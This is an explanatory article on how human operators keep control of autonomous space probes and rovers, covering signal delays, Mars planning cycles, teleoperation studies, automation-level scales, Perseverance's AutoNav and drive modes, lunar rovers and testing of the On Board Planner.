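# Keeping human operators able to take control of autonomous space probes and rovers

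## How people control robots in space

People direct space probes, planetary rovers and robotic arms from a distance, usually from a control room on Earth and sometimes from inside a nearby spacecraft. Soviet controllers operated the first lunar rover, Lunokhod 1, from Earth in 1970. NASA now runs two Mars rovers, Curiosity and Perseverance, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. Radio signals take longer to reach more distant machines, and on Mars many hours can pass with no link. Engineers have therefore left more moment-to-moment decisions to the machines, while keeping ways for people to overrule them. A takeover happens when a person replaces a machine's decision with their own, by stopping the machine, sending a new plan, restricting what the software may do, or steering directly. The signal delay largely determines which of these are possible.

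### Degrees of control

Teleoperation means operating a machine from a distance, either by moving it directly or by sending it instructions. In *Space Telerobotics*, Fong, Zumbado and colleagues (2013) describe a sliding scale from manual to supervisory control. In manual control, an operator drives a vehicle or positions an arm with a joystick and watches it respond. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits, the machine carries them out, and the person checks the result and steps in when needed. Autonomy, the machine's share of the decisions, increases toward supervisory control, but even there the machine has an operator. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) likewise counts any robot that a human controls at a distance as a telerobot, however much autonomy it has.

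A single rover can operate at several levels of autonomy in the same week. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) breaks down Perseverance's driving over its first 562 sols (Martian days of about 24 hours 40 minutes) after landing. For 75.6% of the distance, the rover used AutoNav, software that maps the ground ahead from stereo images and chooses a path around obstacles. For another 21%, it followed a path planned by people and used visual odometry, which tracks ground features between images to measure how far the rover has actually moved. Directed driving, with neither aid, made up 2.4%. The remaining 1% was "guarded" driving, in which the rover follows the human-planned path but stops if the terrain looks unsafe. The people who write the day's commands choose among these modes.

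### Who the operators are

Flight controllers in mission control read telemetry, the data a spacecraft returns about its own state and actions, and send it commands. For a distant probe, much of the work is writing command sequences, which are long lists of timed instructions. In *The History of the Use of Orbiter Relay at Mars*, Gladden and Waggoner (2025) call the people who write these sequences sequencers, and explain that signals take too long to travel to the spacecraft and back for them to work more interactively.

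Rover planners are the engineers who write and check a rover's driving and arm commands. Perseverance's rover planners belong to a robotics team of about 50 people, most of them part-time, which also includes engineers who assess how the rover carried out its previous commands. Verma and colleagues report that this team contributes hundreds or thousands of commands to the plan for nearly every sol (Martian day).

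Astronauts also control robots from inside the International Space Station. They move the station's 17.6-metre arm with two hand controllers, one for shifting the tip and one for rotating it. Ground controllers in Houston operate the same arm for routine jobs, which saves crew time.

Space robots need many operators per machine. More than 300 people worked on ground operations for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity during the first 90 days, and Fong and colleagues note that years later, routine operations still required several dozen people. They attribute the large staff to how serious an error would be on a machine that nobody can replace, and to the amount of analysis each command requires.

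### Where the delay comes from

Round-trip delay is the time from sending a command to seeing its effect. It includes signal travel, relay and processing time. Operators may also have to wait for the next communication window before they can send anything.

| Place | Signal travel, one way | Signal travel, there and back | What else adds to the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | A fraction of a second | A few hundred milliseconds | Command and telemetry processing, about 3 to 10 seconds for ground control of the arm |
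| Moon | About 1.3 seconds | About 2.6 seconds | Processing, and a relay satellite on the far side |
| Mars at its nearest | About 3 minutes | About 6 minutes | Relay passes, hours without a view of Earth, the planning shift |
| Mars at its farthest | About 22 minutes | About 45 minutes | The same, plus a blackout when the Sun lies between the planets |

The station figures come from Fong and colleagues. Most of that delay is processing, which takes at least several times as long as the signal's journey. The Moon figures follow from its average distance of about 384,000 kilometres and the speed of light. For Mars, NASA's *Mars Relay Network* gives distances between 54.6 and 400.2 million kilometres. Marquez, in *Unique Considerations for Human-Robotic Interaction in Human Spaceflight*, puts the one-way delay slightly higher, at four to 24 minutes, and adds that about every two years the Sun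 blocks transmissions between the planets.

Communication with a Mars rover is limited more by the positions of Earth, the rover and the orbiters that relay its data than by the speed of light. Mars's rotation hides Earth from the rover for about 12 hours a day. Even when Earth is in view, the rover's small radio would take a very long time to send its science data directly, so the rover sends the data to an orbiter overhead at up to two million bits per second, and the orbiter transmits them to Earth. According to NASA, three orbiters carry the regular traffic, making a total of three to eight passes a day, and a fourth is in reserve. Some can point an antenna at Earth while they are in contact with the rover, but others record the data first and turn to Earth afterwards, which adds to the delay.

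### One command cycle on Mars

Operators send commands in an uplink and receive data in a downlink. Perseverance receives its plan once each Martian morning, according to SciTechDaily, and returns data several times during the day and night. Tactical planning is the work shift between a downlink and the next uplink, when a team reads the latest data and prepares commands for the next one to three sols (Martian days).

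The team starts from a look-ahead plan covering the next three to five sols, according to *COCPIT*, an account of the mission's planning software by Deliz, Connell and colleagues. The plan already contains the booked communication passes and the activities that scientists and engineers have prioritized. Each day the planners take one or more sols from the front of the plan and hand them to the tactical shift.

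NASA's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC*, written by the student who took the shift's notes, describes the rest of the day. After a kickoff meeting, the team spends about two hours on details such as exactly which rock to study or when to take a picture. They usually don't get confirmation that the previous day's plan ran until near the end of those two hours, so they start from what they expect the rover to have done and correct the plan when the data arrive. If the telemetry shows something unexpected, the team has to diagnose it before the rover can continue as planned.

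The planners then confirm that the rover will have enough power left at the end of the day and that the data most useful for the next decision will come down first. They turn the activities into command sequences and test these against flight rules, the mission's written limits on what anyone may command. Then they lock the plan and transmit it through the Deep Space Network, NASA's antenna complexes in California, Spain and Australia. The note-taker's day lasts about six hours. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of 6.5 hours for the tactical timeline. The length of the shift determines how long the team can wait for fresh data before starting.

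The rover carries out the plan with nobody watching. It drives to waypoints, fixed positions that it must reach before taking up its next instructions. Human planners usually space these no more than 100 metres apart, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The On Board Planner, scheduling software on the rover, may shift the timing of activities. During a drive, other software checks for dozens of possible faults eight times a second and stops the rover if it finds one. A plan can also run for several sols. Perseverance once covered 699.9 metres over three sols without any person confirming its position at the start of each new sol's drive.

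The next downlink shows what happened, and sometimes solving one problem takes more than one cycle. On sol 548 the team planned a 200-metre drive, but the rover stopped after 20 metres on a sand ripple. Its slip (the share of commanded wheel motion that does not move it forward) had reached 65.5%, above the rover planners' limit of 60%. They raised the limit to 90% for sol 551, but the rover stopped again, this time on a separate limit for average slip. For sol 555 they changed all the slip limits, and the rover crossed the ripple. Verma and colleagues rightly describe this as a success for an experienced team, but the crossing took seven sols, and signal travel accounted for only a tiny part of that time.

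### What a takeover can be in each place

Near Earth, a person can steer by hand. Astronauts operate the space station's robotic arm this way, and crews can dock a spacecraft manually if the automatic system fails. Controllers on the ground have less freedom because their link to the station is too slow for direct control with a sense of touch and live stereo video, which Fong and colleagues estimate needs a delay of no more than 25 milliseconds. Because the processing delay also varies, ground teams move the arm only through automatic sequences, and only during predicted periods of reliable communication. To take over, they stop one motion and command another.

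On the Moon, halting and redirecting works well for slow machines. Perseverance averages 98 metres an hour under AutoNav. A lunar rover at that pace would travel about seven centimetres in the 2.6 seconds signals take to travel both ways, so a controller who saw a rock in the camera view could stop the rover in time and send it around. A patient driver could also steer it continuously. But a lander descending at 50 metres a second would fall 130 metres before a correction from Earth could take effect.

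The same calculation shows that operators cannot stop a rover on Mars in real time. At 98 metres an hour, a rover would cover about 10 metres between taking a picture of a hazard and receiving the order to stop when the planets are nearest, and more than 70 metres when they are farthest apart. These figures assume a continuous link, which the rovers do not have. Operators on Earth therefore normally take control by replacing the rover's next plan. They can cancel a drive, tighten or loosen a limit, choose a mode that leaves fewer decisions to the software, or mark a keep-out zone, an area on the rover's map where the software must not drive the rover. Any faster response has to come from systems on board. Fault protection, the set of onboard checks and responses that stop an activity or protect the spacecraft, holds the machine still until people can act. In serious cases it puts the machine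 into safe mode, a minimal state in which it waits for instructions.

### Five conditions for taking control

All these takeovers depend on the same few things, which must be in place when a person needs to take control. The checklist below sets them out, but it is not an agency standard.

1. A working command path. Commands have to reach the machine, and some sign of their effect has to come back. NASA's MAVEN orbiter passed behind Mars on December 6, 2025 in apparently normal condition, and its regular signal never returned. As CBS News' *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter* (2026) reports, engineers sent commands "in the blind" to force its computer to restart. They knew what they wanted the spacecraft to do and had every right to order it, and it made no difference. NASA gave the orbiter up in June 2026.

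2. Enough information. Operators need to know the machine's state and surroundings well enough to choose a better action than the one they are replacing. Before ground controllers first moved the station's arm, they surveyed the workspace by video to confirm that it matched the computer model they had rehearsed on. On Mars the team can see only what the last downlink contained, which is why the order in which data come down is a safety matter as well as a scientific one.

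3. Enough time before harm. The damage has to develop more slowly than the whole loop of noticing, deciding, sending and taking effect. A battery that drains over several days leaves time for that. A wheel about to drop off a ledge on Mars does not, and there the only useful human decision is one that somebody made beforehand, as a limit in the plan.

4. Authority to act. Someone has to be entitled to give the order, and the system has to accept it from them. In the original design of the station's arm, an operator had to throw switches on the astronauts' workstation before any joint would move, so controllers in Houston could not command it at all. That changed in 2005, after engineers had modified the system and strict safety requirements for shared control were in place. Perseverance's planning software enforces a division of authority of its own: which parts of a plan a team member can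 edit depends on that person's role and on the phase of planning.

5. A practised operator. The person who takes over has to be able to do the job at short notice, perhaps after months in which the automatic system needed no help. Perseverance's rover planners must hold certification for both driving and arm work. Full rehearsal is harder to arrange, because simulators and test sites on Earth are least accurate in reproducing the ground under the wheels and the unexpected failures, and those are what a takeover is most likely to involve.

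## Deciding how much to leave to the robot

Researchers began measuring how signal delay affects a human operator several years before any spacecraft made a soft landing on the Moon. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology timed people picking up a small block with a remote hand. The hand could move in two directions and grip, and it followed the operator's movements after a delay of zero, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. They were testing whether people could do careful work this way at all, and how much longer it would take.

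### Moving and waiting

People could operate a remote manipulator despite a transmission delay, and most found the same method without being taught. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, called it "move-and-wait". The operator makes a movement, waits until the delayed view shows where the manipulator's hand ended up, and then makes a correction.

When the picture arrives late, an operator who steers continuously may be correcting an error that no longer exists. The operator sees the hand still short of the block and keeps pushing, although the movement already made would have been enough. The hand overshoots, and the correction then overshoots the other way. Waiting for the picture to catch up after each movement avoids this, but adds one full delay per movement.

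That price is regular enough to calculate. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* gives the formula, which reduces to this once the parts that don't depend on delay are grouped together:

time with delay = time without delay + N × (reaction time + delay) + delay

N is the number of movements the operator has to check before going on. A job that needs four such movements and takes five seconds with no delay would take about 22 seconds with a delay of 3.2 seconds, if the operator reacts in 0.2 seconds. An engineer can count the movements on a workbench with no delay, then estimate how long the job would take on the Moon.

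The early hand was very simple, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for a more capable arm. Black (1970) repeated the work in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, using an arm that could move and turn in every direction. He delayed the camera's view by 3.5 seconds by running videotape through two recorders, one to record and the other to play back. Over 360 trials, three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and placed a plate over a peg, each at an easy and a hard size. All three adopted move-and-wait unprompted, and completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits.

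Black also timed the parts of each job separately. Delay slowed the final positioning most, because operators made many small movements and waited after each one. Carrying an object across open space needed only a few large movements. Operators also had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and their breathing was enough to move it. With no sense of touch, they sometimes pressed the jaws into the table and didn't notice for several cycles. An experiment with three students and some wooden blocks is a small basis for predicting work in space, but its agreement with the earlier experiments is good evidence that the strategy doesn't depend on one device.

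### Shorter delays and faster tasks

The delay at which people stop steering continuously depends on the task. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* puts it between 1.5 and 2.0 seconds for tracing a path at the operator's own pace. When the experimenters set the pace, accuracy fell sharply and some people could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed. The delay is shorter for surgical tasks. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, many participants were already making a move and then waiting to see its result at delays of 0.2 and 0.3 seconds.

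Driving is sensitive to short delays too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, at delays from zero to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. Between 200 and 300 milliseconds, speed first fell by a statistically significant amount and drivers began to stray further from the route. Their brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which suggests that they were working harder even when the delay was too short to make their driving measurably worse.

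With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a smaller loss of performance at shorter delays. It also tested no delay longer than half a second, and a signal takes five times that to travel to the Moon and back. Chen and colleagues suggest 400 milliseconds as the maximum allowable delay because drivers did not slow down any further at longer delays. That is a doubtful safety limit, since accuracy had already declined at 300 milliseconds.

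### Letting the machine make the small corrections

Each wait for feedback lasts a full delay, so operators can save time by waiting less often. A robot that can grip a block on its own doesn't need a person to check each centimetre of the approach. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1966) gave a simulated arm a few automatic programs that the operator could use when helpful. This early form of supervisory control had some advantages on tasks that were hard to control directly.

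A newer experiment shows that the advantage doesn't require a delay. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, asked 16 people in virtual reality to collect rocks with an arm mounted on a lunar rover. In one condition they moved the arm by joystick. In the other they looked at a rock, and the software picked it up only after they pressed a button to confirm the choice. They chose where to put it in the same way. The average time per rock was 47.65 seconds by joystick and 18.43 seconds with gaze-assisted control. Grasping accounted for nearly three-quarters of the time saved.

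The result reversed when the rock had to go into a square ten centimetres wide. People using the joystick got 135 of 144 rocks into the square, compared with 126 for automatic placement, and their average error was 2.43 centimetres rather than 4.12. They could watch the rock come down and correct its position until they released it. He and colleagues therefore propose letting the operator take manual control for the last, precise part of the job.

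That proposal fits an arm close to its operator better than one on Mars. In this experiment, the simulator supplied the exact position of every rock, so the software never had to find one in a picture, and the experiment did not vary the delay. With a delay of several seconds, the operator would be unable to make the continuous corrections that made the joystick better at fine placement, the stage where Black's students had the most trouble.

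### How delay sets the length of a step

The same reasoning applies to a rover that stops after each step and waits for new instructions. Its effective speed is

effective speed = d / (d/v + T + t)

where d is the length of the step, v is the speed of the wheels, T is the round-trip delay and t is the time the operator takes to decide. The denominator is simply the time for one whole cycle of driving, waiting and deciding.

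This illustrative example assumes a rover with a wheel speed of 0.1 metres per second and an operator who decides in five seconds. Perseverance's wheel speed is less than half that, and teams take longer than five seconds to plan a Mars drive.

| Length of step | Moon, 2.6-second delay | Mars, 20-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 205 metres an hour | 3 metres an hour |
| 10 metres | 335 metres an hour | 28 metres an hour |
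| 100 metres | 357 metres an hour | 163 metres an hour |

On the Moon, a rover that moves only one metre per instruction still averages more than half its full wheel speed of 360 metres an hour. The operator's thinking takes longer than the signal's journey, so deciding faster helps most. On Mars, the rover would have to cover about 120 metres between instructions to average half its wheel speed, and a person or an automated system would have to make sure the whole distance is safe.

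Real Mars operations are harder still, because a rover normally gets one new plan per sol (Martian day). A rover that drove 100 metres on each plan would average about four metres an hour over the day, however fast its wheels turned. Operators can inspect nearby ground in images from the last downlink, but rocks and ridges hide what lies behind them, and distant ground appears in too little detail to show whether it is safe. To drive beyond the ground that operators can assess, the rover has to judge the terrain itself.

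The machine's own decisions take little time by comparison. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that Perseverance averaged about 93 metres an hour while driving autonomously, up to December 2025, and about 82 when following paths planned by people, without automatic hazard checks. People choose different modes for different ground, so these figures don't prove that the software drives faster. But they do show that pauses for computation no longer make autonomous driving slow, as they did on earlier rovers.

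### Scales for dividing the work

The best-known scale for describing and comparing these arrangements comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of undersea machines, where communicating by sound also causes long delays. The scale has ten levels, paraphrased here.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing until the person has decided and hands over the action |
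| 2 | Helps to work out the options |
| 3 | Suggests options, which the person may ignore |
| 4 | Selects one action, which the person may ignore |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives the person time to stop it |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports what it did |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program judges that the person should know |
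| 10 | Decides whether to act at all, and whether to report it |

Distance changes how some of these levels work in practice. At level 6, an operator on Earth can stop an action on the Moon if the computer waits perhaps ten seconds before starting it. A rover on Mars would have to report its planned action and then stand still until the next communication pass to give the operator the same chance. Without that pause, level 6 becomes level 7, and the operator learns of the action only after it is over.

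A single level of automation also doesn't suit a machine that does one part of the job alone and leaves another to people. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens assigned separate levels to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An instrument can then collect data automatically while a person makes every decision about how to use them. They also proposed judging a design first by its effects on people, including their workload, their awareness of the situation and the skills they may lose, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

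At NASA's Johnson Space Center, Proud, Hart and Mrozinski turned a similar idea into a design method in 2003. They were working on flight-management software for a future crewed vehicle, and they objected that the existing literature tended to treat complete autonomy as the goal for every system. Their method assigns each function to one of four stages: observe, orient, decide or act. Each stage has its own eight-level scale of automation. Engineers answer questions about how far they would trust automation with the function and whether its benefits would justify the cost of building it. The answers set two upper limits on the level of automation, and the engineers use the lower one. A vehicle designed this way can have highly automatic monitoring and very little automatic decision-making.

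European agencies and companies use a shorter scale to describe how a spacecraft carries out its mission. The scale comes from *Space segment operability*, a common standard of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS).

- At E1, people on the ground control normal operations directly, and the spacecraft has a limited ability to protect itself.
- At E2, the spacecraft stores a plan written on the ground and carries it out at the set times.
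- At E3, it adapts its operations to events, using procedures stored on board.
- At E4, it receives goals and works out its own plan for reaching them.

A Mars rover can operate at several of these levels at once. A command to take a picture at noon is E2. A drive to a waypoint through ground that nobody has seen is closer to E4, although the rover chooses only the route, and people still decide where it is going and why.

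### What a single level leaves out

Critics object to ranking autonomy on a single scale. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in 2012 that the department abandon its debate over levels of autonomy. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and Johnson, 2013) argues that a machine can be self-sufficient without having much freedom to act, or have that freedom without being self-sufficient. It also argues that a scale focused on the machine's share of the work leaves out how people and machines depend on each other.

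The biggest omission for someone who may have to take control is who can interrupt whom. Two rovers may both choose their own paths, but one accepts a stop command at any point in a drive and the other only after the drive has finished. They make the same decisions and could get the same score, but a person can take over only the first in time to prevent damage. It also matters whether the machine can interrupt people. A rover that stops when a planned path looks unsafe overrides its operators, even if it isn't allowed to choose a better path.

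Defenders of levels can reasonably answer part of this objection by pointing out that dividing the work into four functions already gives each function its own level. The ECSS standard also has a separate scale for handling faults. On that scale, F1 means the spacecraft puts itself into a safe state after a failure and waits for operators, and F2 means it can return to normal operations unaided. The distinction is useful to operators because an F2 spacecraft may resume operations without waiting for them.

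A rough ranking of degrees of automation also appears to predict some aspects of human performance. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments in 2014 and found that a higher degree of automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload. But it also made people perform worse when the automation failed, especially if the automation had been selecting actions as well as analysing information. Marquez expects robots to affect operators' awareness in a similar way, but notes that this is an inference, because the analysis covered automated systems in general. She also lists how to divide functions between people and robots as one of NASA's open research gaps.

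A robot's level of autonomy is a useful warning about what the operator may lose, but a specification also has to state who can stop the robot, when they can do so, and how long the stop command takes to arrive.

### How AutoNav chooses a path

Perseverance's AutoNav software shows what handing over a decision involves in detail. Between two waypoints, it repeats a short cycle.

1. The rover's navigation cameras take two pictures of the ground ahead, one from the left and one from the right. Perseverance can do this while its wheels are turning, partly because it has a second computer with a specialised processor for images.

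2. The software finds the same points in both pictures. A nearby rock shifts more between the two views than a distant one, and the size of the shift gives its distance: the gap between the cameras times their focal length, divided by the shift.

3. It turns the distances into a grid of ground heights and joins this to the map from earlier pictures, which also holds the rover planners' keep-out zones.

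4. It rates the ground for features such as slope and roughness. Rough ground gets a higher cost, so the software will accept a longer path to avoid it.

5. It lays out many possible paths made of short curves and turns, and ranks them by the cost of the ground they cross and the time still needed to reach the waypoint.

6. It takes the best-ranked paths in order and checks whether the rover would fit over the ground safely. The first path to pass becomes the next short stretch of driving.

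7. The rover drives part of that path, takes new pictures and starts again. If no path passes, it stops and leaves the problem for people to solve.

The safety check in step 6 has to be quick because radiation-resistant space computers are slow. Calculating exactly how six wheels and a jointed suspension would settle on uneven ground takes too long, so the software uses an approximation that Otsu and colleagues describe in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2020). It finds the highest and lowest ground that each wheel might touch, then works out the worst tilt and the smallest gap under the body that could result. If the map is right and even the worst case is acceptable, the path is safe.

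Earlier Mars rovers used a cruder test. Their software fitted a flat patch about the size of the rover to each part of the map and marked the area as bad if a large rock lay anywhere inside it. Perseverance's software can detect when a rock will pass between the wheels, so it can find paths through ground that the older method would reject.

The height map shows the shape of the ground but not how firmly the surface will hold. Loose sand can be smooth and gently sloped and still trap a wheel. People therefore still mark suspicious ground in advance, and the rover has a separate way to detect when its wheels are turning but it isn't moving.

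### How visual odometry corrects the rover's position

Visual odometry software picks out distinctive points on the ground, such as the corners of small stones, and uses a stereo pair of pictures to locate each one in three dimensions. After the rover moves a little, it takes another pair, and the software looks for the same points near the positions it predicts from the number of wheel turns.

Some matches will be wrong, because one stone can look much like another. The software discards points whose apparent movement doesn't agree with the rest, then calculates the change in the rover's position and direction that best fits the remaining points. It uses this result to update the rover's position, in place of the estimate from the wheels.

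The difference between the two estimates gives the slip. If the wheels turned far enough to travel one metre but the pictures show that the rover moved 40 centimetres, slip is 60%. Fault protection checks this figure against the slip limit in the day's plan. The corrected position also keeps the keep-out zones in the right place relative to the rover. If the rover overestimated how far it had driven, it could steer around a zone too early and drive into it.

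Visual odometry needs ground with enough detail to track, and its small errors add up over a long drive. People on Earth have usually corrected the accumulated error by matching the rover's pictures to maps made from orbit. Maimone and colleagues report that Perseverance did this itself in February 2026, after a 159-metre autonomous drive. It took five stereo pairs, turned them into an overhead view and matched that view to an orbital map stored on board. It accepted the new position only after two runs of the calculation agreed. A rover that can correct its own position this way can drive much further on a single plan without planners having to allow for a growing error.

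### Four drive modes

For each part of the route, rover planners choose a mode that determines how much of this software may affect the drive. The modes defined in *Roving on the Edge* divide authority between planners and software in four ways.

| Mode | Who chooses the path | What happens at an obstacle on the path |
|---|---|---|
| UNGUARDED | Rover planners | The terrain map has no say, and the rover follows the path |
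| GUARDED | Rover planners | The rover stops |
| AVOID_KOZ | Software, around keep-out zones only | The rover goes around marked zones but doesn't avoid other obstacles |
| AVOID_ALL | Software | The rover goes around both keep-out zones and hazards it detects |

UNGUARDED gives operators the most control over the path and the most responsibility for it. They may use it for a short, precise approach to a rock when they already have good pictures of the ground. The rover can still run visual odometry in this mode, and other checks, such as tilt or slip limits, can still end the drive.

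The rover gathers and analyses the same information about the terrain in GUARDED mode as in AVOID_ALL. GUARDED lets the software veto the planners' path, while AVOID_ALL also lets it choose a replacement. A mistaken veto does little harm if the rover is standing on firm ground, but any veto may lose a sol of driving. That helps to explain why AVOID_ALL became the standard mode for autonomous driving and GUARDED accounts for very little of the distance.

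AVOID_KOZ would suit ground where people trust their own map but are content to let the software find a way around the areas they marked. Nobody had used it on Mars by December 2025.

Even AVOID_ALL leaves people much of the work. Before Perseverance's longest one-day drive, on June 19, 2025, the team worked out how early the motors would be warm enough to start and how late the rover could continue before the Sun shone into its cameras. They also timed a pause for the rover to check its direction against the Sun. The software then chose the path for 98% of the drive, but people set the waypoints, keep-out zones and limits, and chose the mode.

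### Driving on the Moon

The Moon is close enough for people on Earth to choose a rover's path themselves, as Soviet controllers did with Lunokhod 1 in 1970 and Lunokhod 2 in 1973. Each vehicle had a crew of five in Crimea: a commander, a driver, a navigator, an engineer and an operator who kept the antenna pointed at Earth. The driver steered with a control stick while watching a television screen.

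The screen showed still pictures, which arrived every few seconds at best and about every 20 seconds at the slower settings. At the lower of its two speeds, 0.8 kilometres an hour, a Lunokhod could travel more than four metres between slow pictures, not counting the 2.6-second signal delay. The crew had to remember what lay between the wheels and the ground shown in the last picture. Even with this very direct form of driving, the vehicle could stop itself if its sensors detected too much tilt.

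Lunokhod 2 covered about 39 kilometres, far more than any Mars rover managed for decades. But live control didn't protect it from a misjudgement. In May 1973 the crew drove it into a crater, where its open lid, which carried the solar panel, scooped up soil from the wall. When they closed the lid for the night, the soil fell onto the radiator, and the vehicle overheated. The crew had a working link and time to act, but they couldn't see the lid and the crater wall well enough to know that they needed to.

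Drivers of NASA's VIPER, a rover built to look for ice near the Moon's south pole, send it a waypoint a few metres away instead of steering it with a joystick. The rover drives there, stops, and sends back new pictures for the next decision. Much of the mapping and position-finding runs on computers on Earth, which can be far more powerful than anything on the rover. Perseverance, on Mars, has to run that software on board because results from Earth would arrive too late. VIPER's drivers can use the computers' analysis and still approve every stretch of the route.

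The communication delay is short, but VIPER's polar site makes the choice of steps harder. The Sun stays near the horizon, so small rocks cast long shadows and the rover needs headlights to see into them. Earth also drops below the horizon for about two weeks each month. Before they lose contact, the drivers have to move VIPER to a place with enough sunlight for it to survive without them.

VIPER has not yet flown to the Moon. NASA cancelled the mission in July 2024 because of rising costs and delays, although engineers had already assembled the rover. In September 2025 the agency chose Blue Origin to deliver it, with a landing planned for late 2027. The contract first covers the design work for carrying the rover, and it gave NASA the option to order the delivery after the first flight of the company's Blue Moon Mark 1 lander.

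## Testing hardware and software before relying on them

People on Earth see what a Mars rover decided only after it has acted, so they need evidence beforehand that its decisions will be safe. Engineers get much of this evidence from verification, which checks that software meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what the mission needs. Both are harder for software that can change its own schedule, such as the On Board Planner, which joined Perseverance's regular operations in October 2023.

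### From fixed times to a flexible schedule

Before the planner, every Mars rover worked from a master sequence, a list of commands that woke the rover, started each activity and shut the rover down at times people had fixed in advance. If a drive ended 20 minutes early, the rover stayed awake, using power, until the next fixed time.

An activity that ran late could cancel the next one and any others that depended on it. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, explain that operators allowed enough time to keep this to fewer than one plan in 100. This caution left time unused. Activities on Curiosity took 28% less time than planned on average, as Parjan and Gaines report in *In OBP We Trust*. Cautious energy estimates can also force planners to leave out useful work. On sol 1170, Curiosity's planners dropped one activity and shortened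 another because the predicted battery charge was too low.

With the On Board Planner, operators send a list of up to 100 activities instead of a timetable. They give each activity a priority, the hours when it may run, the resources it needs and any conditions it must meet. The planner then builds the schedule in priority order.

1. It takes the most important activity and starts with the hours that operators allow for it.
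2. It removes any times when the activity would break a condition, draw too much power or run the battery too low.
3. It adds the heating that motors or instruments need first, and makes sure the rover will be awake.
4. If everything fits, it fixes the activity in place and goes on to the next one. It doesn't move an activity to make room for a less important one.

Computer scientists call this method greedy. It doesn't backtrack, so it can miss a schedule that a person would spot. Suppose two one-hour activities need the same camera. The more important one can run between 10:00 and 14:00, and the other only between 10:00 and 11:00. If the planner puts the important one at 10:00, it drops the other, although both would fit if the important one started at 11:00. Operators have to foresee such clashes when they set priorities and permitted hours.

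The planner works this way because its 133-megahertz processor is slow and also handles about 90 other tasks. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that building a schedule took six seconds on average in the first year, which is fast enough to repeat many times in a sol.

Small changes don't need a new schedule. A companion program checks about once a second whether the next activity can start. If the rover is idle and everything is ready, the program starts the activity early. If the motors are still too cold, it delays the start, and if the delay grows too long, it returns the activity to the planner. The planner rebuilds the schedule after larger changes, such as an activity failing or ending much earlier than expected. In the first year, this flexibility added nearly 800 metres of driving.

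Engineers also limited what the planner can affect. It can't move communication passes, so it can't schedule the rover to sleep through a pass when operators might send new orders. It starts activities by calling command sequences that people have written. Its requests to sleep go through the same checks as a command from Earth, and the same fault monitors guard against both human mistakes and the planner's.

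### Why a flexible schedule is hard to test

Engineers can rehearse a fixed timetable from beginning to end, but with the planner, each departure from the expected schedule creates a branch. A drive that ends late leads to a different schedule from one that ends early, and the next activity can then also end early or late. Temperature and battery charge add more branches. In flight, the planner has built between five and 55 schedules per sol, with an average of about 16.

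If a plan has 20 activities and each can end early, on time or late, there are 3²⁰ possible combinations, or about 3.5 billion. A simulator running six times faster than real time needs about four hours for one sol, so one copy of it would take about 1.6 million years to try every combination, even without varying the weather.

A finite set of tests has to represent an unlimited number of possible Martian days. The Mars 2020 team made testing more manageable by keeping the planner's design simple. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, describe a feature that would have predicted how long each scheduling run would take and adjusted the planner's timing to match. The engineers left it out because the gain didn't justify the extra code and testing. They also replaced a calculation that might have run for an unpredictable time with a table lookup, which helped them prove that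 the planner always finishes.

### The test campaign

For the planner's first release, the team divided 154 requirements among 32 groups of related tests, called verification activities. Reviewers approved the tests in advance, and engineers then ran them and checked the results for anything unexplained. In a second review, reviewers decided whether the results counted as evidence. Reich and Chien later reported 35 activities, 182 test cases and 139 requirements passed, so the two accounts evidently use slightly different counting methods.

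Most tests covered a single capability, such as heating a motor, waking the rover or responding to a fault. Engineers created the condition they wanted to study, for example by feeding the software a false temperature. A smaller group covered whole scenarios, in which all these capabilities had to work together.

Earlier teams had relied more on scenarios to test planning software for the Earth-orbiting satellites EO-1 and IPEX, where conditions vary less than on the Martian surface. Reich and Chien argue that this approach wouldn't have been enough for Perseverance. A scenario can succeed without running a rare but dangerous piece of the code, which a test of one capability can target directly. But a test of one capability can miss a problem that appears only when two capabilities interact, so the team needed both kinds of test.

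Perseverance had been working on Mars for more than a year when most of this testing took place, so engineers could use plans that the rover had carried out under the old system. They converted plans from sols 100 to 600 into the planner's format and ran them again in simulation, along with records of how long activities took and how much charge the battery held.

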